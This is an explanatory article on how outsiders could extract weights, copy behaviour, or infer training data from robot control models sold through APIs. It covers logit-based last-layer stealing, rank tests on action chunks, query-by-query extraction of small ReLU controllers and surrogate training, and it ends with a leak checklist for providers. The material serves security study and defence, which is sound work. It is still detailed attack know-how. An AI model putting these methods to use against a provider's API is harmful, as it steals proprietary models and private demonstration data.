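# Model inversion and reverse engineering of robot control models accessed through an API

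## What a robot control API returns and what can leak

A robot control model is a neural network that turns camera images, sensor readings and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into a plan or a set of motor commands for a robot. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends images and an instruction over the network and receives the plan or commands in return.

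Companies have offered language models through APIs for years, and some robotics companies want to do the same with their models. Physical Intelligence (2026), a San Francisco startup, says that someone with an idea for a language app can call an existing model, while someone with an idea for a robot has no equivalent to build on. An API lets developers build on a model without giving them its weights, the numbers (often billions) that are set during training and determine what the model does.

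Security researchers call this black-box access. The user can choose inputs and record outputs but cannot see the weights, the gradients (the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights) or the internal activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an output). Every output depends on the weights, and the weights depend on the training data, so a large enough set of outputs carries information about both. How much an outsider can recover, and how much effort it takes, varies a lot with the kind of model and what the API returns.

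### Planner models and action models

A planner model takes in video, images, sound or text and returns text. That text may be an answer about the scene, a list of steps, a position in an image, or a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something. It contains no motor commands. The main example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer declares the robot's lower-level controls as tools, such as a navigation routine or a separate motor-control model, and streams video to the planner. The planner then calls those tools one after another and estimates from the video whether each step is complete.

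Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives an example from an earlier version of the model. The prompt includes a picture of a kitchen and asks for the positions of several objects, including a dish rack, a faucet, a rice cooker and a unicorn. The model returns each position as a pair of numbers between 0 and 1,000, with the vertical coordinate first. The prompt asks only for objects in the picture, so the model should return no pair for the unicorn. The customer's own software combines the points with depth readings and works out how the arm should move.

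An action model returns the motor commands themselves. Most current ones are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built by training a model that already handles images and language on recordings of robots at work. Modal, a cloud company, runs the model that Physical Intelligence uses to control its own robots. The model takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's proprioceptive state (its own measurements, such as joint positions), and returns motor commands for the next fraction of a second (Modal, 2026).

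The two kinds often work together, with the planner at the higher level, but they are quite different targets for an outsider who wants to copy or probe them. A planner is close to an ordinary language model that also takes camera images, so findings about language-model APIs should apply with little adjustment. An action model returns long lists of real numbers and has far fewer customers, and there is much less evidence about it.

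### Who can get access

Google has made its planner publicly available but restricts access to its action model. Hansen and Xu announced on 30 July 2026 that developers could use the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a browser tool for trying out models. The planner is still in early access on Google's enterprise platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a documentation page last updated on 4 September, refers interested customers to their account team.

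*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the action model Gemini Robotics 2 on the same July day, as a model for whole-body control and fine dexterity. Developers could apply for early access through a waitlist, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. A successor, introduced on 10 November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), is also closed to the general public. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying Ars Technica, adds that the new model runs on cloud servers and that Google has given it to partners including Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Restricting access to the action model is by now a settled policy. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had already offered that generation's planner to all developers and its action model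 to select partners.

Physical Intelligence opened a beta of its Pi API on 13 October 2026. Its website has a waitlist and describes a service in which customers upload data, fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of their own recordings) and run it from the cloud on their own robots. Two weeks later, 中村 (2026) reported in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that the service was still a trial that took applications. Generalist, another robotics startup, also opened a waitlist on 13 October, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. A third company, Dream Labs, offers a model that needs no fine-tuning but works only on fixed robots with two arms.

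A waitlist changes who can attack the model. Anyone who queries the Pi API has applied, probably has a contract, and has told Physical Intelligence something about the robot and the task. On its application form, the company also asks how many hours of teleoperation data (recordings of a person steering the robot) the applicant has. None of this limits what an approved customer can do with the answers. The public planner has far more possible attackers, and its operator knows less about each.

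Physical Intelligence has published the code and weights of its first general model, π0, in its *openpi* repository, which offers base models trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. An outsider who wanted to copy the hosted model would therefore start with the weights and architecture of an older, related model. The API withholds the newer weights and data.

### From one query to an action chunk

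Roboticists call a rule that turns observations into actions a policy. Write o for the observation at one moment (the images plus the joint readings), ℓ for the instruction and A for the answer. An action model is then a probability distribution over answers,

p(A | o, ℓ), where A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H),

and each query returns one A from it. Every a is a list of d numbers, usually one for each joint. The whole of A is an action chunk, a block of H consecutive motor commands that the robot receives in answer to a single query.

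The API returns actions in chunks so that the robot can keep moving between network round trips. *From π0 to π0.7*, a personal tutorial by fusheng-ji, notes that "the robot cannot act like a chatbot" because an arm needs smooth commands at a high rate while objects slip and new camera frames arrive.

Later sections use one invented robot to keep the arithmetic concrete. It is an arm with seven joints that takes 50 commands a second. Each query returns a chunk of 50 commands, and the arm executes the chunk in full before the next one takes over. That gives:

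- 7 × 50 = 350 numbers per query
- one second of movement per query
- 3,600 queries per robot-hour, and so 1.26 million numbers

At four bytes per number, an hour of API responses for one robot takes up about five megabytes. The images the customer sends take up far more space, but the customer already has them.

The rate of 50 commands a second is realistic. Al Jazeera's *فيزيكال إنتليجنس*, an Arabic profile of Physical Intelligence, gives the same figure for π0. The example also assumes that the arm uses each chunk to the end, which is less typical, since many controllers request a new chunk before the old one runs out so that the robot can react to changes. If the arm discarded the second half of every chunk, it would send 7,200 queries an hour to execute the same number of commands. A legitimate customer can therefore send well over the example's 3,600 queries an hour, which matters to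 anyone trying to detect a copier by counting queries.

### Three ways to produce the numbers

Action models generate a chunk in one of three common ways. A customer may see only 350 numbers in each case, but the information behind them differs.

Discrete action tokens are the closest to a language model. A language model writes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, one after another. To get movements out of it, a developer can cut each joint's range into intervals, say 256 of them, and assign a token to each interval. The model then gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole chunk of tokens z₁, z₂, … is the product

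p(A | o, ℓ) = ∏ₖ p(zₖ | z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, o, ℓ).

For the example arm, this simple scheme requires 350 tokens for every second of movement, and a joint with a full turn of range would move in steps of 1.4 degrees. Both are awkward, so developers compress the movement data. Physical Intelligence's FAST tokenizer represents the movement across a chunk as a set of frequencies and uses few tokens for the unimportant ones. The openpi repository includes a model, π0-FAST, that generates such tokens in sequence. The model computes a probability for each token whether or not the API returns it, which matters for leakage. The raw scores behind these probabilities are called logits. Some language-model APIs have offered customers the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities.

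Direct regression computes all 350 numbers in one pass, Â = f(o, ℓ), without using the vocabulary. Training brings Â closer to the chunk a human demonstrator produced in the same situation, for instance by minimising the sum of the absolute differences. The model has no probabilities to return, and the same query gives the same answer each time, apart from rounding on the server. The method is known to work poorly when demonstrators disagree. If half the recordings steer the gripper to the left of a cup and half to the right, the best single answer under a squared-error loss is the average, which steers the gripper into the cup.

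Flow matching avoids the average by drawing a sample. *Household Help*, a summary of the π0 research, describes a model that learns to remove noise from actions. In training, the developer takes a demonstrated chunk A, a chunk ε of pure random noise and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

The network v sees the mixture together with o, ℓ and τ, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To answer a query, the server draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. With ten steps, each one is

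A_(τ+0.1) = A_τ + 0.1 · v(A_τ, o, ℓ, τ).

One draw of noise may end to the left of the cup and another to the right. The customer receives only the end point, not the noise or the steps in between. The server could calculate how probable a given chunk was, but this takes extra computation that a robot doesn't need in order to move. In the openpi repository, the π0.5 model, an improved π0, supports only flow matching.

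What an outsider learns by repeating a query depends on how the model generates actions. A regression model returns the same action, so the repeat reveals nothing new. A flow-matching model returns another sample, and enough samples show how widely its actions vary for that input. A model that outputs action tokens could reveal the whole distribution over actions in a single query if the API also returned log-probabilities.

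### What each interface exposes

Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) documents the planner's interface. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens of input and returns up to 65,536 tokens of text. It supports tool calls, output in a format the developer specifies, and "thinking", which is intermediate reasoning before the answer. A separate streaming version handles live video but lacks some features, including caching and batch processing. The documentation does not list log-probabilities or fine-tuning, which is weak evidence that they are unavailable. A test request to the live service would settle the question.

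For the action model, public information is thinner. Physical Intelligence describes functions on its website and leaves the format of a reply open.

| What the customer can observe | Planner (Gemini Robotics ER 2) | Action model (Pi API beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Answers, steps, image positions, tool calls | None advertised |
| Actions | Only as calls to the customer's own tools | Motor commands |
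| Log-probabilities | No entry in Google's list | None advertised; flow matching produces no token probabilities |
| Timing | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No entry in Google's list | Yes, on the company's servers |

The table includes timing because no operator can hide it completely. Customers need answers quickly and can always measure how long they take. Modal and Physical Intelligence built a direct streaming connection that added only 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay. Over such a link, the response time is close to the computation time, which depends on the size of the model and the number of steps. However, that figure comes from Physical Intelligence's own test robots, and a customer on an ordinary connection will see a noisier signal.

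Fine-tuning deserves more attention than the other rows. Most action models need it in practice, since the example robot in one customer's kitchen and a wheel loader on a building site have different joints and tasks. It also lets the outsider supply part of the training data and observe the result, as well as query the model. Fine-tuning puts the customer's own secrets on the server too. A customer who uploads recordings of its production line needs to know whether they stay in its private copy of the model or flow into the shared one that other customers query. Understanding Robots predicts that the experience of individual customers might improve the model for everyone. That doesn't necessarily mean their recordings will be used for training, and a buyer should get the answer in the contract.

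All of this assumes that the weights stay on the server, which may not be true for every customer. Understanding Robots reports that Physical Intelligence and Generalist both ask applicants whether they need local inference, meaning that the model runs on or next to the robot. Customers may need this to avoid delay. Sunday Robotics, for example, moved its software from the cloud onto its humanoid because home Wi-Fi was too erratic. When a developer ships weights to a machine that another company built, limits on an API can't protect them, so their protection depends on the hardware.

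### Three things to protect, and who wants them

An operator has three assets behind the API: the model's weights and architecture, its behaviour, and its training data. People tend to call the theft of any of these "stealing the model", which makes it hard to choose a protection.

An API can leak the model itself, meaning the weights stored on the server and the model's architecture. Recovering these from answers to queries is called model extraction, a term that goes back to Tramèr and colleagues, who copied simple classifiers from commercial prediction services in 2016. A competitor would want the weights to save the cost of training. An attacker may want them to search for inputs that make the robot fail without sending the API any suspicious queries.

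Copying a model's behaviour, regardless of the numbers that produce it, also counts as model extraction. The outsider records pairs of inputs and answers and trains a new model, the surrogate, to give the same answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and is often done with permission. The usual measure of success is fidelity, how often the surrogate gives the same output as the target, whether or not that output is correct. This measure needs care for robots because two chunks of 350 real numbers will almost never match exactly, and under flow matching even the original's output varies between queries with the same input. A surrogate can also fold the towel equally well even if every number in its output differs from the target's.

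Most outsiders would probably try to copy the model's behaviour. A rival would get a working product, which was also the attraction of the distillation campaigns against language models in 2026. An ordinary customer might be tempted too, because a copy running on the robot has no network delay or API fees. Understanding Robots gives possible replication as a reason the leading companies may never open their APIs to the general public.

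The training data consists largely of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions, also called trajectories. Demonstrations are expensive to produce. The proprietary recordings for π0 came from seven robots and covered 68 tasks, according to *Household Help*. Demonstrations can also be private, because a robot's camera films whatever is in front of it, such as someone's kitchen, a worker's hands, or the order in which a factory assembles a part. UA.News reports that humanoid robots with Gemini Robotics 2.5 have assembled components in several Mercedes-Benz plants. If footage from a place like that enters a shared model, the carmaker has reason to care what the model returns.

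Two kinds of attack target the training data. Model inversion reconstructs training records, or features typical of them, from the model's outputs. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the term in 2014, when they used a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer patients' genetic markers. Membership inference only tests whether a given record was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues introduced that term to machine learning in 2017 with tests on commercial classification services. A rival of the factory would want inversion, since it has no footage of its own to start from. Membership inference suits someone who already has the record, and that person may well have a good reason to use it. For example, a household or company could use it to audit a developer it suspects of using its recordings without consent. Researchers have already measured this kind of leakage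 on action models.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classes extraction as a model-to-model attack, and inversion and membership inference as model-to-data attacks. It also collects evidence that one kind of attack can enable the other. Outsiders with a good surrogate on their own computer can use its weights and gradients to attempt inversion out of the operator's sight. Membership inference can also become reconstruction if an attacker generates many candidate records, tests each for membership and keeps those that pass. An operator that worries only about the privacy of its demonstrations therefore still has a reason to care how easily somebody could copy the controller.

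## Checking whether the outputs reveal weights or architecture

The strictest form of model extraction recovers a model's weights. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of production language models, and they could do so only because the APIs of the time let customers work out a score for every token in the vocabulary. Most action models return too few numbers for this method to work. Small, simple controllers are easier to reverse engineer, so a provider that hosts one should check it separately.

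### How logits give away the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the final step of the computation. By that point the model has turned the prompt into a hidden state x, a list of h numbers, and h is called the hidden width. The model multiplies x by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is the list of logits:

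z = W · x

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each logit vector contains 32,000 numbers, but 4,096 numbers determine all of them. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, and an outsider with enough vectors can count those dimensions.

A model with four tokens and a width of two shows how. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and send three prompts:

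| Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, 1) |

The third logit vector is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. An outsider can find 1.4 and 0.2 from the first two entries alone, then check that they also give the right third and fourth entries. Unrelated numbers would almost never pass this check. The logit vector for every further prompt is also a combination of the first two vectors, so the width must be two.

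With thousands of vectors, the outsider puts them side by side in a matrix Q and computes its singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. The singular values for the three vectors above are about 9.48, 3.77 and 0. Real servers work with limited precision, so values that should be zero come out as small numbers. The outsider therefore looks for the sharpest drop, which is the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found that drop at 2,047.

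The method's estimates of model width were off by at most one on five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. The method measures the dimensions in use, and the gap between that number and the full width could be much larger for robot control models.

The same calculation recovers W only up to an unknown h × h matrix G, giving W · G. In the small example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions. To check their result, the researchers solved for the G that best fit the recovered matrix to the true weights of the open models. The remaining error was 100 to 500 times smaller than a randomly initialised matrix would give.

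### The attack on OpenAI's models

No production API known to the researchers returned complete logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to the logits of chosen tokens to steer the output. For any one prompt, a log-probability is the logit minus a constant that all tokens share, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The researchers used the bias to bring different tokens into the top five, then subtracted the bias and assembled the full logit vector from many queries.

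OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

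The estimates are for models whose last layer the researchers chose not to extract. Even for ada, finding the width took up to two million queries, and extracting the last layer took up to 20 million.

The attack recovered only the last layer. In LLaMA 7B, that layer would hold 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because the computation before the last layer is nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although its width gives a rough indication of the whole model's size.

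OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. One remedy in the paper is to refuse requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, because access to both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Refusing them makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. With the bias alone, an outsider can adjust a token's score until it just becomes the model's top choice, then work out the logit from the size of the adjustment. The best version took 3.7 queries per logit.

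### What language-model APIs return today

Published accounts disagree about which log-probabilities commercial APIs return. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still giving access to them, and only for a handful of models. *What do your logits know?* (April 2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models as returning the scores of the top 20 tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports that most providers reveal only the log-probability of the generated token and no longer accept a logit bias. Settings differ between models and change often, so a test request to the exact endpoint is more reliable than these accounts.

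Twenty scores are far fewer than the width of a large model, and without a bias the customer can't choose which twenty come back. Ellis and colleagues showed that even one score per query can be used to estimate the width. Their method samples the same prompts repeatedly, records the log-probability of each sampled token, and keeps the tokens that have appeared under many of the prompts. This fills a matrix like Q, but very slowly. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four.

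The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model and cost 12 to 190 times as much as the earlier attack. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, estimating one model's width would cost about $400,000.

Depth is much cheaper to estimate, because response time depends on it. For a long prompt of n tokens and a model with L layers, the researchers use

T ≈ β · L · n² · h + α

and fit α and β on open models whose L and h they know. This part of the attack takes only ten million tokens, though it needs an estimate of the width first. For models with at least three billion parameters, the errors in depth and total size averaged about 53%, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. For smaller models they often exceeded 100%. The researchers have not tried the method across different serving systems, and an outsider rarely knows what hardware a provider uses. Under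 good conditions it could distinguish a model of 8 billion parameters from one of 80 billion.

This kind of measurement can work on a robot planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, which accepts very long prompts. Another method works from text alone. Ellis and colleagues describe 2026 work by Li that estimates a model's size by asking it obscure factual questions, on the grounds that storing more facts takes more weights. Both methods are harder to use on an action model, because its images usually become a fixed number of tokens, which leaves little room to vary n, and it doesn't answer questions.

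### Attempts to get past the last layer

Finlayson and colleagues studied how far an outsider could narrow down the unknown matrix G. Most language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere. W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an outsider who can fit that ellipsoid to the outputs learns how W stretches each direction. This leaves only a rotation or reflection of the hidden state unknown.

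Fitting it takes about h²/2 complete logit vectors and recovers only the last layer. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like gpt-4-turbo. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. The researchers carried out the fit on a model with one million parameters and a width of 64, and extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years.

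Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered information about a model's internal weights, but under conditions much more favorable to the attacker. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and most VLA models, contain a feed-forward block in each layer. Hasan and Vassilev assumed that the attacker could send any input directly to one such block and read its raw output. In small image models, 8,193 queries recovered the directions of the block's first-layer weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A substitute block built on those directions gave the same classification as the original more than 92% of the time.

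Customers of an ordinary API can't send inputs to an inner block. They might be able to under split inference, where a developer divides a model between the robot and the server. Hasan and Vassilev mention this as a case where such access could arise. A robotics company might split a model to avoid uploading full camera images. The customer's own machine would then handle intermediate values that stay private when the model is fully hosted. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the block's input width, so a width of 4,096 would require about 34 million, and the server would have to expose a single block instead of a long stack of them. Despite these limits, the point where the model is split is worth checking.

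*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) is a theoretical study of when queries determine the weights of attention layers, the other main component of a transformer. It uses a simplified setting, which its impact statement describes as having no immediate implications. None of this work recovers the earlier layers of a production language model through its normal API.

### The rank test on an action model

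The experiments above used language and image models. The reasoning below applies their algebra to the example arm, which receives 350 numbers per query, but it is not based on any experiment on a robot API.

In a regression model with a linear last layer, the chunk is Â = W · x + b. If each chunk has 50 time steps of seven numbers each, the matrix of collected chunks has 350 rows and therefore at most 350 non-zero singular values. This limit is the same whether the hidden state x has 1,024 numbers or 10,000, so the outsider learns only that the width is probably at least 350. The outsider can't recover W either, because the chunks fill all 350 dimensions instead of a smaller subspace that would reveal something about W. Many action models apply one small layer to each time step separately, so the outsider gets only seven numbers for each hidden state.

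The outputs would reveal a narrow last layer. If its width is 128, the singular values should drop sharply after the 128th, once the outsider has subtracted the average chunk to remove b. At one query per second, 350 queries take less than six minutes.

The result would be hard to interpret from outside, however. Robots move smoothly, so two commands sent a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly the same, and that alone makes the singular values fall off quickly. A drop at 40 might mean that the arm's movements have about 40 independent patterns, even though the model is 1,024 wide. GPT-2 Small has the same problem on a smaller scale. The provider knows the true width and can tell whether the drop reflects the model's width or the arm's movements, but an outsider may not be able to.

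The same limit applies to action tokens. Suppose an action model has LLaMA 7B's width of 4,096 and the API returns scores for 256 action tokens. The collected scores span at most 256 dimensions, too few to reveal the width. Using all 350 tokens in a chunk doesn't help, because each position has its own hidden state, so the outsider only gets more vectors of the same length.

This protection depends on the API hiding the scores for the rest of the vocabulary. A VLA model that began as a language model may compute a score for each of 32,000 tokens, including words it never uses to move the arm. If the API returned all those scores, or accepted a logit bias that could bring any token into the returned results, the model's last layer would be as exposed as ada's.

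With flow matching, the simple linear relation disappears. The server starts from random noise ε and adds ten corrections. Even if each correction comes from a linear last layer, the customer receives

A = ε + W · x̄ + b

where x̄ is the average of ten different hidden states. The customer doesn't know ε, which varies in all 350 directions, so the chunks aren't confined to a smaller space that W determines. The layer can't be narrow in any case. To cancel the noise in every direction, it must be at least as wide as the number of outputs it produces. A narrower layer would leave raw noise in the motor commands, and the arm would shake.

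### Small controllers made of ReLU units

Some robots use much smaller models for balancing or walking. Such a controller may read a few dozen joint angles and speeds and return a target for each joint. If it is a plain ReLU network and returns precise numbers, an outsider may be able to recover it almost completely.

A ReLU unit computes max(0, w · x + b), so it outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A network of these units is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate, and each time a unit switches, the slope jumps. Consider a single unit with two inputs:

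f(x₁, x₂) = 5 · max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6)

On one side of the threshold both slopes are 0, and on the other they are 10 and 15. The two weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 3. If we take them to be 2 and 3, the threshold must be 6, because (3, 0) is one of the points where the switch happens and 2 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 6. The remaining factor of 5 could belong to this unit or to the next layer, but the network behaves the same either way.

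*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how the attack works through a whole network layer by layer. The outsider varies the input until the output's slope jumps, measures the slopes on both sides, and works out the unit's weights up to scale and sign. A further step determines which side the unit is active on. Once the outsider knows the first layer, they can calculate its effect and start on the second.

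Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this approach in 2020 to extract a digit-recognition network of about 100,000 parameters with roughly three million queries. In *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), Abad, Carlet and colleagues counted the queries needed to estimate a single unit's weights in networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 units. After locating a switch, they needed 1,570 queries, compared with 6,268 for a version of the 2020 method.

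The number of queries needed per unit is twice the number of inputs, plus two. A walking controller with 48 inputs would take 98 queries per unit, or about 25,000 for a first layer of 256 units. At 50 queries a second, that would take less than nine minutes, not counting the search for the switches.

Deeper layers are harder to recover. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) had access to gradients, hidden activations and the target's own parameters, which no customer would have. They still recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network. With leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a little signal through below the threshold, they recovered 51 to 57 units.

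Precision matters just as much, because the attack depends on small differences between outputs. Abad and colleagues simulated three levels of it:

- With 64-bit arithmetic, recovery was essentially exact.
- With 32-bit arithmetic, their basic method had a typical error below 0.003, on a scale where each unit's weights have a total length of 1.
- With 16-bit arithmetic, only 1 to 2% of attempted crossings gave a usable measurement, and the error rose above 0.1.

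*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) likewise rules these attacks out for its own target, a larger image model running in 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding only the returned numbers is a weaker obstacle, because if the server still computes precisely, the outsider can change the input in larger steps within one linear region, making the change in the output exceed the rounding.

Some services return only a label, such as "grasp" or "release". The outsider must then trace the boundary where the label changes and look for bends in it, since a bend shows that a unit has switched. According to Abad and colleagues, the first attack of this type needed a manageable number of queries but exponential computing time, and a 2025 method reduced the time to polynomial. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether that holds in general. Few robot services benefit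 from this difficulty, because most return motor commands, which are numbers.

None of these methods carries over to a large action model. Carlini and colleagues explain that the methods fail on production language models because these models use attention, normalisation and activations other than ReLU, are far larger than any network extracted in this way, and return numbers of limited precision. Language models also take text as input, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. This is less of an obstacle with robots, because a customer can change a reported joint angle very slightly, although pixel values in an ordinary camera image change only in whole steps. Flow matching makes extraction harder because it uses fresh noise for every answer, which hides small differences unless the customer can hold the noise constant.

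### A check for providers

A provider can test for these leaks before opening an API, with the advantage of knowing the right answers.

1. **List every number in a raw response.** Include fields that the documentation leaves out, such as token scores, intermediate values and the random seed. Then list the settings that change what comes back, above all a logit bias.
2. **Compare outputs with width.** For each set of scores or commands that comes straight from a linear layer, count how many values a customer can obtain for one hidden state. If there are no more values than the layer's input width, the rank test can't reveal that width.
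3. **Run the rank test where there are more.** Send varied queries, more of them than the width, and compute the singular values. A sharp drop at the true width should worry the provider, because an outsider with the same answers could recover the last layer up to the unknown matrix G.
4. **Test small ReLU controllers separately.** Repeat a query to see whether the answer is identical, then change one joint reading slightly and calculate the slope. If the slopes on both sides of a known switch match those computed from the real weights, an outsider could recover at least the first layer.

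A leak of approximate depth or size through timing is less serious, and it matters least to a company that has already published an earlier model, as Physical Intelligence has. A worrying result in the third or fourth test is a reason to change the interface before customers get access.

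## Estimating the cost of copying a robot controller

An outsider who can't recover a model's weights can still try to copy its behaviour by training a surrogate on its outputs. Researchers have done this with small simulated controllers, using roughly 5 to 50 million queries. Nobody appears to have published a copy of a VLA model made this way. The evidence suggests that copying everything a large action model can do would be expensive, but that an ordinary customer might be able to afford to copy its behaviour on a single task.

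### Training a surrogate from answers

The outsider chooses inputs, records the target's outputs, fits the surrogate to them and compares the two models on inputs the surrogate hasn't seen. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, did this with text classifiers that returned only a label. After 536 queries, a copy of a film-review classifier agreed with the original on 86.5% of the test set.

The choice of inputs greatly affected how closely the surrogate matched the target. When the researchers copied a hate-speech detector using 574 random sentences from Wikipedia, the surrogate agreed with it 48% of the time. Agreement rose to 81% when they used the same number of sentences selected for relevance and variety. Wang and Luan distinguish outsiders who have data resembling the target's training data from those who must generate inputs and improve them using the target's answers. A robotics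 customer usually has the first group's advantage, because its own cameras supply suitable images.

Dai and colleagues measured both fidelity, which they call agreement, and accuracy. If the target labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, a surrogate that copies every answer, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy.

Action chunks almost never match exactly, so an outsider could instead measure the average difference for each joint and compare it with how much the target's outputs vary between repeats of the same query. If a flow-matching model's outputs for the same query differ by two degrees on average, a surrogate whose outputs differ from the model's by two degrees on average may already be a perfect copy.

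### High fidelity without task success

A surrogate can score well on recorded data and still fail on a robot. Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, compressed Octo-Base, an open robot model, from 12 layers to eight. This was authorised distillation, with much more access than an API gives. The student started with eight of the teacher's layers and was trained to match the teacher's hidden states as well as to predict recorded actions.

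On 600 recorded trajectories, the student's gripper predictions were 99.6% as accurate as the teacher's, and its error in the direction of movement was the same. Jia then let both models control a simulated arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 trials, but the student succeeded in none.

In 24 of the trials, examined more closely, the student moved the aubergine in 18 and the teacher in 20. The student grasped it in 11 and the teacher in 20. The student never got it to the basket, while the teacher did so in 15. An outsider who measured only how often the student moved or grasped the aubergine would have thought it was partly working.

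The student tended to command too little upward movement, but adding a constant upward correction, whatever its size, left it at no more than one success in 36 trials. Further training on the original data also failed, as did adding recordings from Bridge, a public dataset from the same task domain.

Jia tested one model family on one task in one simulator, so the result doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a provider can't judge a surrogate by its fidelity on recorded data alone.

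### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistake changes what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photo has no effect on the next photo. If the surrogate moves the gripper one centimetre further left than the target would have, the next image shows a position that the target may never have reached. In that case, the surrogate has no training example for the position and is likely to make a larger error.

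In 2010, Ross and Bagnell bounded how much a learner's errors can worsen its performance in behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict an expert's recorded actions. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in states the expert visits.

Until its first mistake, the learner follows the expert's path, so ε describes it correctly. The chance that it makes a mistake somewhere along the way is at most T × ε. After that, it may be in a state that the training data doesn't cover, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, which adds at most T to the cost. The extra cost is therefore at most

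T × ε × T = T²ε.

For T = 300 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 300² × 0.001 = 90 out of a possible 300. A surrogate that matches the target 99.9% of the time could lose up to 30% of the possible score. If each step is one query from the example arm, 300 steps take five minutes.

This is a worst case, and a robot that can recover from its mistakes will do better. However, the calculation treats every action as either right or wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in 2025 that when commands are continuous, the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

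Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 how to avoid most of this growth if the expert can answer questions. The learner first attempts the task itself. The expert then says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers and tries again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly

u × T × ε,

where u is the most that one wrong action adds to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over afterwards. Here, ε is the error rate in the states the learner reaches. With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is 0.3u. If a wrong action typically costs ten steps to put right, u is 10 and the extra cost is about 3 instead of 90.

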